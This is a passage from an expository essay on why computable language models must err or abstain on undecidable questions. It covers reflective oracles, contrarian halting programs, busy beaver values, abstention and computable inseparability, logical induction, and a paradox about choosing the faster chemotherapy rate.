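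Now let M be a contrary program, which queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 1, but then 1 − q would be 0. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 0, but then 1 − q would be 1. The only remaining possibility is q = 1/2, which the rules allow. The oracle and M then each output 1 half of the time, and there is no contradiction.

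Two such programs can also predict each other. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs that could predict each other perfectly, whichever was about to lose would switch, so no pair of choices would be consistent. With a reflective oracle, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who use such an oracle to maximise their expected winnings always play a Nash equilibrium.

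They also prove that a reflective oracle exists, but the proof uses a general fixed-point theorem and gives no way to build one. They do give a method for some finite sets of queries, those whose programs make only a limited number of queries, all from the same set. Finding consistent answers then amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium of a certain game, which an ordinary algorithm can do.

No program that always finishes can be a reflective oracle for all queries, even if it can toss coins. If one could, a contrary program could go through the oracle's possible coin tosses and calculate, to within 0.1, the probability q that the oracle answers 1 about the contrary program. The contrary program outputs 0 if its estimate is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. If it outputs 1, a reflective oracle would have q = 1, so the estimate would be at least 0.9 and the program would output 0 instead. If it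 outputs 0, then q = 0, so the estimate would be at most 0.1 and the program would output 1 instead. This is again the rule with a sudden jump. The program cannot use this rule with a true reflective oracle, because it can only consult the oracle, not simulate it.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program can still approximate some reflective oracles. The approximations eventually get arbitrarily close, but one can never tell how close they are.

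Even a perfect reflective oracle would not help a model correctly answer "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If the model tosses a coin to choose its answer, it is wrong whether it outputs "yes" or "no". It could correctly predict that it will answer "no" with probability 1/2, but that prediction doesn't answer the yes-or-no question.

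## What must a model that always answers get wrong about halting?

Whether a program halts does not depend on any language model, so the halting problem avoids the main weakness of the diagonal questions, whose correct answers come from reversing what models output. It is a true instance of claim (b), that there is one fixed, meaningful class of questions on which every model fails somewhere. The result assumes that the model must answer "yes" or "no" to every question of the form "Does program p halt on input x?" and cannot decline.

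Mohsin and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that every computable model under this rule gets infinitely many halting questions wrong. Their proof is short and, unlike their proof of Theorem 2, correct. Suppose a model h made only finitely many errors, say 500. A program could then store the correct answers to those 500 questions in a table, answer from the table when a question was in it, and otherwise run h. This program would always finish and would never be wrong, so it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

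The patched program would exist even if nobody could work out which 500 questions belong in its table, and its existence is enough for the contradiction. Nothing in the argument is specific to language models. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, treats the forced-answer case as an immediate consequence of classical theorems and does not claim it is new.

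The same idea gives the slightly stronger result that no program can determine, for every halting question, whether h answers it wrongly. If one could, another program could run h, reverse the wrong answers and solve the halting problem. This is true even of a model that always outputs "yes", which is wrong about exactly those programs that run for ever.

### A program that does the opposite

Unlike the table argument, a contrarian program identifies a particular error. Like the program q in the usual proof about halting, it obtains a prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite, but here the prediction comes from the model. The program must include its own complete text in its question to the model, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that one can always write a program with access to its own text.

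It is not obvious that this is possible, because a program that contained a quotation of itself would need a quotation inside the quotation, and so on. The trick is to use one piece of text twice, as in this instruction:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Carrying out the instruction produces the instruction itself. A program can likewise reproduce its own text by storing the text of its main part as data and using that data twice, once to reconstruct the line that stores it and once to reconstruct the main part.

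The contrarian program for h, which we can call c, takes no input and has three steps.

1. Assemble the full text of c.
2. Run h on the question of whether c halts.
3. If h outputs "yes", loop for ever. If h outputs "no", stop.

Since h always finishes, c always reaches the third step and makes h's answer wrong.

Whether c halts does not depend on who is asked, unlike the correct answer to "Will you answer 'no' to this question?". The program c contains a full copy of h, so it behaves the same way after the developers retrain their model, and the retrained model may well be right about it. If h outputs "no", then c halts, and a model that always outputs "yes" is also right about c. Anyone with enough computing time can find the correct answer by running the copy of h. But the retrained model has its own contrarian program, which contains a copy of the new model.

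Hamkins and Nenu use the recursion theorem in the same way to show that no program can add infinite decimals digit by digit. Such a program would take two programs, each of which prints the digits of a number, and print the digits of the sum. Let one number be 0.222..., and let the other come from a program b that prints 7s while it runs the adding program on 0.222... and b itself. If the adding program starts its answer with 0, b switches to 8s and the true sum is above 1. If it starts with 1, b switches to 0s and the true sum is below 1. Addition is an ordinary subject, but this failure requires a number designed to defeat one particular adding program. The sums that people usually ask about have finitely many digits, and the school method gets all of those right.

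### One mistake in many spellings

One contrarian program easily gives infinitely many. Programmers can add idle lines to a program, such as a line that sets an unused variable to 0. Let cₙ be the contrarian program with n idle lines, which it includes when it assembles its own text. Then h is wrong about c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, each time for the same reason. (Adding idle lines to c₀ without changing the text that it assembles would not be enough. The longer program would still contradict h's answer about c₀, but h might give a different answer about the longer program and be right.)

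So an infinite number of errors may be one mistake repeated over infinitely many ways of writing the same program. A user who came across several of them would probably count them as one.

However, h must also err on programs other than these spellings. A program can recognise c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on by their form and reverse h's answers about them, which gives a new model that agrees with h on every other question. By Theorem 3, the new model still errs infinitely often, and all its errors are also errors of h. But some of these errors concern the new model's own contrarian programs, and the argument does not show that the rest concern programs that look any more natural. The argument therefore does not guarantee that h is wrong about any program written for another purpose.

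### How long is the contrarian question?

People can only ask questions of limited length. There are finitely many such questions, so a program could answer them all correctly from a table. Undecidability alone therefore doesn't rule out a program that answers all of them correctly, but it is still worth asking how large such a program has to be.

Suppose that a program of m bits always answers and is right about every program of up to n bits. The contrarian program for it consists of those m bits and a fixed number of further bits, k, for the three steps. The original program is wrong about the contrarian program, so the contrarian program must be longer than n bits. Therefore m + k > n, or

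m > n − k.

A program that decides halting for all programs up to n bits thus needs about n bits. The size of k depends on the programming language. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Gregory Chaitin works out a closely related bound for Ω, the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by coin toss will halt. In Chaitin's language, a program that prints the first N bits of Ω must be more than N − 8,000 bits long. His *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* explains that those N bits are enough to decide halting for every program of up to N bits.

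About n bits are also sufficient. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) describes a method that only requires knowing how many programs up to a given length halt. It runs all the programs in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. If every string of up to 40 bits counts as a program, there are about 2.2 trillion programs. A table of their answers would take up 275 gigabytes, whereas the number that halt fits into 41 bits. A short program that gives all the answers therefore exists, but it is useless in practice because there is no general method for finding this number, and the time until the last of these programs halts grows faster than any computable function of the length.

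The contrarian question for a large language model is very long because the contrarian program has to contain all the model's parameters. A trillion (10¹²) parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, and the code that runs the model and the three extra steps add very little. A context window, the most text that a model can take in at once, might hold a million tokens (words or parts of words), which is four megabytes at about four bytes per token. The question is therefore about 500,000 times too long. A deployed chatbot would reject it or cut most of it off, whereas the model in the theorem must accept questions of any length.

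The model is far larger than the size bound requires for the questions that do fit. A program that is right about every program of up to four megabytes must take up roughly four megabytes or more, and the model is 500,000 times that size. So neither Theorem 3 nor the size bound rules out a two-terabyte model that correctly answers every halting question it can read. Such a model would settle a great many mathematical conjectures, and nobody knows how to build one, but computability theory does not show that it is impossible.

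The contrarian question can be shortened. If a smaller program computes exactly the same answers as the model, the contrarian program can contain that smaller program instead. The contrarian program could also call the model over the internet, which would take only a few lines. But then the answer depends on which model it calls, and the question is again about the model being tested.

A model may also fail on much shorter programs that have nothing to do with the contrarian ones. It might misjudge a five-line loop, for example, because it miscounts. The proof does not identify any short program that models must get wrong, nor does it show that they get short programs right, so one has to measure their accuracy.

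### Busy beavers

Research on very small Turing machines gives an idea of what halting questions of limited size are like. A Turing machine is a simple program that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. At each step, the symbol it reads and its current state determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. In 1962 Tibor Radó considered machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, that start on a tape full of 0s. There are only finitely many such machines for each n. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of them takes before halting.

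Anyone who knows S(n) can decide whether an n-state machine halts by running it for more than S(n) steps. If the machine is still running then, it will never stop. So no program can compute S(n) for every n. But each value is just a whole number, and mathematicians have determined the first five.

| States | Busy beaver value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |

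Proving the fifth value took decades. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine in 1989 that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and a year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is, and the proof-checking program Coq has verified the proof. Of the almost 17 trillion five-state machines, 181,385,789 remain once redundant ones are left out. The collaborators wrote programs that each decide whether the machines in a large family halt. This left thirteen machines, each of which needed its own proof that it never halts. One of them settles into an endless loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. In July 2026, contributors completed a second version of the proof in another proof checker, Lean, after one of them had used Claude to translate most of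 it (BusyBeaverWiki, *TMBR*, 2026).

Blanchard and colleagues published the list of machines with a verified answer for each, which is a real example of the table in the finite argument. A chatbot that can consult the list can correctly answer every halting question about those machines.

The sixth value is still unknown. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, finding it requires solving a problem about a six-state machine called Antihydra. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which says that, from any positive integer, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1 always leads to 1. Progress on other six-state machines sped up in September 2026, and BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of this to AI solvers.

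Halting questions can therefore be both very short and very hard. In these researchers' notation, a six-state machine fits into 41 characters. But a hard question does not force a model to answer wrongly. If a model has to say whether Antihydra halts, one of the two possible answers is correct, so a guess may be right even if nobody can confirm it.

### Machines that set theory cannot settle

A machine with more states can search for a counterexample to a conjecture, as the program for Fermat's last theorem does. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts if and only if the conjecture is false.

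A machine can also go through every possible proof in ZF, a standard list of axioms for set theory that can serve as a basis for almost all of mathematics. Suppose it stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, there is no such proof and the machine runs for ever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZF cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the machine runs for ever.

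In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson constructed the first explicit machine whose behaviour standard set theory cannot settle. The machine had 7,910 states and used a different mathematical statement, which Harvey Friedman had claimed was independent of set theory without publishing a proof. Others have since found much smaller machines. The table shows some of the records listed in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*.

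| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

A language model can correctly answer whether these machines halt. If ZF is consistent, the machine with 215 states does not halt, and a model that says so is right, even though the answer cannot be proved from the axioms of ZF. It can be proved from stronger axioms, such as ZF plus the assumption that ZF is consistent. The question would be unanswerable if every answer had to come with a proof in ZF, but the forced-answer rule requires only a "yes" or "no".

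### Undecidable problems in other subjects

Many undecidable problems are not about computers. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) surveys examples from logic, algebra, geometry and analysis, all proved undecidable by reduction from the halting problem.

| Problem | Question | Proved undecidable by |
|---|---|---|
| First-order entailment | Does this statement follow logically from these axioms? | Church and Turing, 1936 |
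| Word problem | In a certain algebraic system with finitely many rules, does this string of symbols equal the identity? | Novikov, 1955, and Boone, 1959 |
| Tiling | Can copies of these coloured square tiles cover the plane so that touching edges match? | Berger, 1966 |
| Diophantine equations | Does this polynomial equation have a solution in whole numbers? | Matiyasevich, 1970 |

The proofs translate the halting problem into other problems. For tilings, a method turns any program into a set of tiles so that, if we knew whether the tiles could cover the plane, we could tell whether the program halts. A program that was right about every set of tiles would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The table argument then shows that a model forced to answer is wrong about infinitely many sets of tiles.

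All four are natural query classes that mathematicians had reasons to ask about before anyone knew they were undecidable. Hao Wang, who proposed the tiling problem, expected it to be solvable. He conjectured that any set of tiles that can cover the plane can do so in a repeating pattern. If that were true, one could solve the problem by searching at the same time for a repeating pattern and for a square region that the tiles cannot cover, because one of the searches would succeed. Berger's proof implies that some sets of tiles cover the plane only without repetition. Poonen shows an example with just 13 tiles.

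For these classes too, the failures that the proofs construct are contrarian programs, encoded as questions of the relevant kind. People are unlikely to ask such questions. For example, nobody would draw a set of tiles that encodes a two-terabyte program.

Small changes to a class can also make it decidable. No general method can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, but Alfred Tarski found one for solutions in the real numbers. The word problem is undecidable for some groups (the algebraic systems in the table) but easy for all finite ones. A program can decide whether two knotted loops in ordinary space are equivalent, but not whether a three-dimensional knot in five-dimensional space is unknotted. So a class may be undecidable as a whole even though the part people use is routine.

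One of Poonen's examples is software that marks mathematics homework, which sometimes has to decide whether a student's expression defines the same function as the one in the answer key. If the expressions can contain whole numbers, a variable, addition, multiplication, sines and absolute values, no program gets this right in every case. Students' answers are usually short enough for standard methods, though.

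The undecidable questions that chatbot users ask most are probably about what a program does. A programmer may want to know whether a program can ever delete a certain file. No program can answer every such question correctly, because it could then be used to solve the halting problem. Given any program p that does not touch the file, we can add a final line that deletes the file, and the new program deletes it if and only if p halts. Rice's theorem extends this result to every other non-trivial property of what programs do. Some of these properties are even harder to decide than halting. Hamkins and Nenu explain that Turing's original problem, whether a program prints infinitely many digits, would remain unsolvable even for a program that could look up the answer to every halting question.

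### Does random sampling help?

A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random may answer the same question "yes" one time and "no" the next. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro investigated whether a machine with a random element can do anything that a deterministic machine cannot. As Antonelli, Dal Lago and Pistone (2024) describe in *On Randomized Computational Models and Complexity Classes*, the four attached a device to the machine that prints 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and counted a string as part of the machine's output if it appeared with probability above one half. If p is a computable number, as it is for a fair coin, a deterministic program can list the same set of strings.

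Randomness does not help with halting if the model always finishes. For any question, a program can go through every sequence of coin tosses the model might use, calculate the probability of each answer, and output the more probable one (or "yes" if there is a tie). This program is deterministic and always answers, so by Theorem 3 it is wrong about infinitely many questions. On each of them, the original model gives the wrong answer at least half of the time. *Hypercomputation* reports the general result that a probabilistic machine that is more likely than not to be right on each input can compute only what ordinary programs can.

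A program that ignores the question and tosses a coin is right half of the time on every halting question. For every model that uses random sampling, there are infinitely many halting questions on which it does no better than that. According to a version of a 1956 result given in *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects* (2013), any single infinite sequence that a probabilistic machine prints with positive probability is computable. The sequence of correct answers to all halting questions is not computable, so the model's chance of getting every one right is zero.

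The argument needs p to be computable. If the digits of p encoded the answers to all halting questions, one could estimate those digits by tossing the coin often enough. Nobody has such a coin, and the random numbers in a chatbot usually come from an ordinary program that imitates coin tosses.

Randomness can help with requests that have many acceptable answers, as Leonid Levin points out in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010). Suppose someone asks for a string of n bits that no program shorter than n − 100 bits prints. Fewer than one string in 2¹⁰⁰ fails this condition, so tossing a coin n times almost certainly gives an acceptable string. No deterministic program can do this for every n, because the program combined with the number n would itself be a program that prints the string, and for large n it would be shorter than n −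 100 bits. Randomness doesn't help in this way with a halting question, which has only one correct answer.

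## Does it help to allow "I don't know" or a probability?

The halting theorem in the last section assumes that a model must answer "yes" or "no" to every question. A model that may also output "I don't know" can avoid all errors by giving that output every time, but it would then be useless. The important measure is therefore how many definite answers a model can give without ever making a mistake.

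Imamura makes this precise by treating an AI system as a function that outputs Yes, No or Abstain. The system is sound on a class of questions if none of its definite answers to them is wrong. It covers a set of questions if it gives a definite answer to every question in the set. A sound system is therefore right about every question it covers.

A simple system can answer halting questions soundly by running the given program for a million steps, outputting Yes if it stops in that time, and abstaining otherwise. We can extend its coverage by adding tests for endless loops. For example, if a program without input returns to exactly the same state, including everything in its memory, it will repeat forever, so the system can safely output No. But *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out that programs can loop in ever more convoluted ways, and no fixed algorithm detects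 them all.

A system that always finishes and never gives a wrong answer can't answer Yes for every program that halts. If it did, any other output would mean that the program runs for ever, and the system would solve the halting problem. For the same reason, it can't answer No for every program that runs for ever. Adding a finite table of correct answers would only produce another system with the same limits, so the original system must say "I don't know" for infinitely many programs of each kind.

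### Two classes that no program can separate

Imamura's main theorem applies to questions that look much easier. Among programs that take no input, let A be the class of those that stop and output 0, and B the class of those that stop and output 1. We ask a system "Does this program output 0?" and require a definite answer only when the program is in A or B. Anyone can find the answer for such a program by running it. Still, no system that always finishes can be sound and cover both classes.

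To see why, take any system F that always finishes. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program d that runs F on the question "Does d output 0?" If F outputs Yes, d outputs 1. If F outputs No or Abstain, d outputs 0. So d always belongs to A or B. If F gives a definite answer about d, the answer is wrong, and if F abstains, it fails to cover d.

A set separates class A from class B if it contains everything in A and nothing in B. Two classes are computably inseparable if no program that always finishes can decide membership in any set that separates them. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) uses programs that output 0 and programs that output 1 as a standard example.

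Imamura's lemma connects this notion to abstention. If a system outputs Yes on all of A and No on all of B, then the questions on which it outputs Yes form a set that separates A from B. If the system is computable and always finishes, a program can decide membership of that set by running the system. So no computable system that always finishes can be sound and cover both sides of a computably inseparable pair. This holds however the system answers questions outside A and B. Imamura claims only a clearer way to state what abstention can and cannot achieve, not a new result in computability theory.

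An algorithm can even find the uncovered question if A and B have a stronger property, which *Commutative Action Logic* (2021) defines as effective inseparability. If one program lists a set that includes all of A, another lists a set that includes all of B, and the two sets do not overlap, the algorithm can use the text of the two programs to compute an item in neither set.

### Provable and refutable sentences

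Imamura's example uses Peano arithmetic, a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. It proves some sentences, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and refutes others, such as 2 + 2 = 5. If it is consistent, there are sentences it neither proves nor refutes. One might hope for a program that answers Yes to every provable sentence, No to every refutable one, and abstains on the rest.

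No program that always finishes can do this, because the provable and the refutable sentences are computably inseparable. For every program p, there is a sentence of arithmetic stating that p outputs 0. If p outputs 0, Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence by going through the run step by step, and if p outputs 1, it can refute the sentence in the same way. A program that handled all provable and refutable sentences correctly would therefore also handle every program in A and B correctly.

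So a sound system of this kind must sometimes abstain on a sentence that has a proof or a refutation. When it answers "I don't know", the axioms may still settle the question, and the system may have stopped searching before it found the proof or refutation.

The obstacle does not arise in simpler theories. Presburger arithmetic has addition but not multiplication. It can express that every number is even or odd, but not Goldbach's conjecture, because it cannot define the prime numbers. An algorithm can decide every sentence of Presburger arithmetic, and Tarski's method does the same for the algebra of the real numbers. Imamura adds that we cannot infer from the existence of such an algorithm whether a deployed language model will answer correctly.

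### Abstaining and running for ever

A system that is allowed to run forever can cover both sides of these pairs. To find out which digit a program outputs, it runs the program and waits. To classify a sentence, it goes through all possible proofs in order and stops if it finds one that proves or refutes the sentence. If the axioms are consistent, this search never gives conflicting answers, and it eventually classifies every provable or refutable sentence but runs forever on the rest.

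Someone who has waited an hour for such a system cannot tell whether the answer will come in a minute or never. After an explicit "I don't know", they at least know to stop waiting. A deployed chatbot always finishes, so the relevant version of the theorem is the one with explicit abstention.

Imamura also proves that allowing a system to run for ever does not help with certain harder pairs. For example, suppose a program shows a digit on a screen and may replace it from time to time. We ask whether the display eventually settles on 0, and only require answers about programs whose display settles on 0 or 1. Watching the screen never confirms the answer, because the digit might still change. For any system F, we can write a program that shows 0, runs F on this question about the program itself, and changes the display to 1 only if F outputs Yes. Yes is then wrong because the display settles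 on 1, and No is wrong because it stays at 0. If F abstains or never finishes, the display also stays at 0, so F has failed to give a required answer.

### Every sound system can be improved

For halting, we can extend a system by finding a question it doesn't answer and adding the correct answer. Let F be a sound system that always finishes, and let c be a program that runs F on the question of whether c halts. If F outputs No, c stops. If F outputs Yes or Abstain, c loops for ever. Both definite answers would be wrong, so F must abstain. c therefore runs for ever, and the correct answer to add is No.

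We can build a better system that outputs No on c and agrees with F about everything else. We can verify the new answer by running F on c, because seeing F abstain shows that c never stops. The better system also has a contrarian program, whose answer we can add in the same way, and so on. A single system can include all of the infinitely many answers added this way, but it too has a contrarian program. Therefore, no sound computable system has the greatest possible coverage.

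This argument does not show that there is any fixed question every system must fail to answer. F fails on the program c, but F's successor does not. For any program that runs for ever, some sound system outputs No on that program and abstains on everything else. The difficulty is finding out whether a given program, such as the Antihydra machine, runs for ever.

*Pointwise provable equality and the failure of composition* (2026) applies a similar argument to formal proofs. It uses a program that takes the text of another program and searches for a proof, from some consistent axioms that include Peano arithmetic, that the other program runs for ever on its own text. It stops if it finds one. If this program were given its own text and found a proof, it would stop, and the axioms would also prove that it stops, which would make them inconsistent. So it runs for ever, but the axioms cannot prove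 this. Adding this fact as an axiom gives a stronger theory, but there is then another fact of the same kind that the new theory cannot prove.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use this kind of argument to prove that no AI system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. They call a system accurate if it is sound, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

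In the simplest case, a program queries the system about whether the program always stops. The program then loops for ever if the answer is yes, and stops otherwise. An accurate system cannot answer yes, so the program stops. People who assume that the system is accurate can prove that the program always stops, but the system cannot output the right answer.

The theorem is correct for these definitions, but it requires the system to match people on every problem, including one built from the system's own code. In the simplest case, people don't need to trust the system, because they can run it and see that it does not answer yes. Another program could do the same. Trust matters in the general proof, which allows for systems that may run for ever or answer at random. In that proof, the constructed program runs other programs that the system has approved, so it is certain to stop only if all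 those approvals are correct. But a second system that assumes the first is accurate could give the same proof that a person would. Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not aim to separate human reasoning from every AI system.

### Refusing to answer in "some formal world"

In a short remark on refusal, Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. But they argue that once it answers a question outside its training data, the diagonal construction applies to that answer, so the model "will hallucinate in some formal world".

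This departs from their formal definition, which counts every output other than the correct answer as an error, even "I don't know". If we exempt refusals, the remark is true, but it does not show that the model is wrong about anything in particular. For example, a program that adds whole numbers and abstains on every other question outputs 5,555 when asked for 1,234 + 4,321, whether or not anyone has given it this sum before. The program hallucinates in a formal world where the correct answer is 5,556, but in arithmetic it answers infinitely many questions and is never wrong.

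The remark is another instance of claim (a), that for each model there is some possible truth on which it fails. It is still reasonable as a point about learning from examples, because no finite set of examples rules out a truth that breaks the pattern at the next question. A model could only repeat answers from its training data if it had to be safe in every formal world, but it can do much more if it only has to be right about addition. Whether developers encourage models to abstain when they should is a separate matter, and Imamura mentions evidence that common evaluation methods reward guessing.

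### Putting a price on unproved sentences

A model can also give a probability instead of choosing between a definite answer and "I don't know". Ordinary probability theory does not help much with mathematical questions, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. It requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies this, since a true statement follows from anything, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not calculated the digit cannot meet this standard.

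In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a weaker one. They consider a reasoner that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slow process outputs theorems. The probability of a sentence is the price of a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices, using any strategy a program can compute in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not.

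For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day never risks more than a fixed amount, and gains 50 cents on each share once the theorem is published. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

Undecided sentences need special treatment because no proof ever settles their value. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a market paid out only when someone proved a sentence, it would just estimate whether the sentence is provable. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares in every assignment of truth values that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. Suppose the axioms prove "X or Y" but neither X nor Y on its own. If X costs 20 cents and Y costs 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5, and they are worth at least $10 in every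 consistent assignment. If the prices stayed that low, the trader could repeat the purchase forever, so a logical inductor has to change them.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can be a logical inductor. Their algorithm combines all the traders into one and chooses each day's prices so that the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to at most $1 over all days. A fixed-point theorem shows that such prices exist, and it applies because traders have to respond continuously to prices. A trader therefore can't use a rule with a sudden jump, like the ones that defeat numerical forecasts.

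### What the probabilities guarantee

The probability of each sentence converges to a limit, which is 1 for provable sentences, 0 for refutable ones, and strictly between 0 and 1 for undecided ones. If the price of an undecided sentence went to 0, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, a third below 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would spend less than $1 in total on an unlimited number of shares, and no theorem would ever rule out that each share is worth $1.

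A logical inductor also learns patterns before proofs are available. Suppose a program can quickly write down a series of provable sentences whose proofs get longer and longer. The probability that the inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n then approaches 1, even if the proof only appears much later. If no efficient method can predict certain distant digits of π, the probability it assigns to such a digit being a 7 approaches 10%.

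Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to halting, for any series of programs that can be written down efficiently, however long the programs themselves take to run.

| Programs in the series | Probability given on day n |
|---|---|
| All halt | That the nth program halts: approaches 1 |
| All provably run for ever | That the nth program halts: approaches 0 |
| All run for ever, perhaps unprovably | That the nth program halts within f(n) steps: approaches 0, for any computable f |

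If a program runs for ever but the axioms cannot prove it, the reasoner's probability that it ever halts stays above 0 in the limit, though the reasoner learns not to expect it to halt soon. Similarly, a logical inductor based on the axioms of Peano arithmetic never becomes certain that they are consistent, even in the limit, but it learns to expect no contradiction in proofs of up to f(n) symbols.

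Probabilities also help with questions about the reasoner itself. Consider the sentence "On day n, the probability of this sentence is below 80%". It is false if the reasoner gives it a probability of 80% or more on day n, and true otherwise. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the probability on day n approaches 80% as n grows, and gets so close that no efficient trader can profit from guessing whether it is slightly above or below.

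### What they do not guarantee

None of these results specifies how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any level of certainty, a deadline after which the sentence's probability always exceeds that level if the sentence is provable. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a day after some level's deadline when the probability does not exceed that level. The first search succeeds if the sentence is provable, and otherwise the second does, because an unprovable sentence's probability has a limit below 1. But no program can decide provability in Peano arithmetic, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

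Logical induction also doesn't guarantee a good answer to any particular question. If we replace a logical inductor's probabilities on finitely many days with nonsense, it is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every probability to 0 on day 23. Even in the limit, a true but undecided sentence need not have a high probability.

A reasoner's track record can look bad even when its probabilities are sensible. Suppose a billion sentences in a row are either all true or all false, depending on a single digit of π that nobody can predict. The reasoner should give each sentence a probability of 50%, but the share that turns out to be true will be either 0% or 100%. Panigrahy and Sharan report that a limit like theirs also applies to systems whose probabilities match how often the programs they judge stop.

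Imamura's theorem applies again when probabilities are turned back into answers. Suppose a system runs a logical inductor for a number of days that depends on the length of the question, then outputs Yes if the probability is above 99%, No if it is below 1%, and Abstain otherwise. This system always finishes, so it must be wrong or abstain on some sentence that Peano arithmetic proves or refutes. Running it for more days may correct that answer, but no computable schedule of days works for every sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", partly because it uses computing resources inefficiently.

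## Can questions from arithmetic and science force errors?

The undecidable classes described so far mostly concern programs, proofs or fairly abstract mathematics. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, argue that errors are also unavoidable in basic arithmetic, such as working out which of two medical treatments delivers a dose faster. Their argument relies on the fact that the same question can be worded in many ways. They say that an AI system reasons consistently if it always answers and, whenever it answers one wording of a question correctly, it also answers every equivalent wording correctly.

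The paradox is that for some collections of problems, a program can solve every problem if each has one fixed wording, but when the wording can vary, any program that always answers will get at least one wording wrong.

### Choosing the faster treatment

In their main example, a patient can receive two chemotherapy treatments, which deliver a drug at rates a₁ and a₂ per second. The task is to choose non-negative durations x₁ and x₂ that minimise the total time, x₁ + x₂, while keeping the total dose, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, equal to 1.

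If a₁ = 1/10 and a₂ = 1/2, treatment 1 alone takes 10 seconds and treatment 2 alone takes 2 seconds. Mixing them takes longer than using treatment 2 alone, because a second of treatment 1 delivers only as much as a fifth of a second of treatment 2. So the answer is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2. Whenever the rates differ, the patient should receive only the treatment with the higher rate. If the rates are equal, for example a₁ = a₂ = 1/2, any two durations that add up to 2 seconds are correct, such as 2 and 0, or 0.3 and 1.7.

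When the question gives the rates as fractions p/q and r/s, a program can find the larger with a single comparison, between ps and qr. This works for all positive fractions.

### Numbers described by programs

The difficulty arises when the question describes each rate by a program. In 1936 Turing called a number computable if a machine can write down its decimal digits. Bastounis and colleagues use a closely related definition, in which a program describes the number a if, for every whole number n, it outputs a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of a. Many programs describe the same number. One program for the number 1 outputs 1 every time, and another outputs 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on.

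Suppose we run the programs for both rates and get 0.50 and 0.45, each accurate to within 0.01. Then treatment 1 is faster. If we get 0.50 and 0.49, either treatment could be faster, so we need better approximations. This method eventually finds the faster treatment if the rates differ. If they are equal, it never stops, because the rates could always differ at a later digit. Reading the text of the programs sometimes reveals a tie, but no method recognises every tie.

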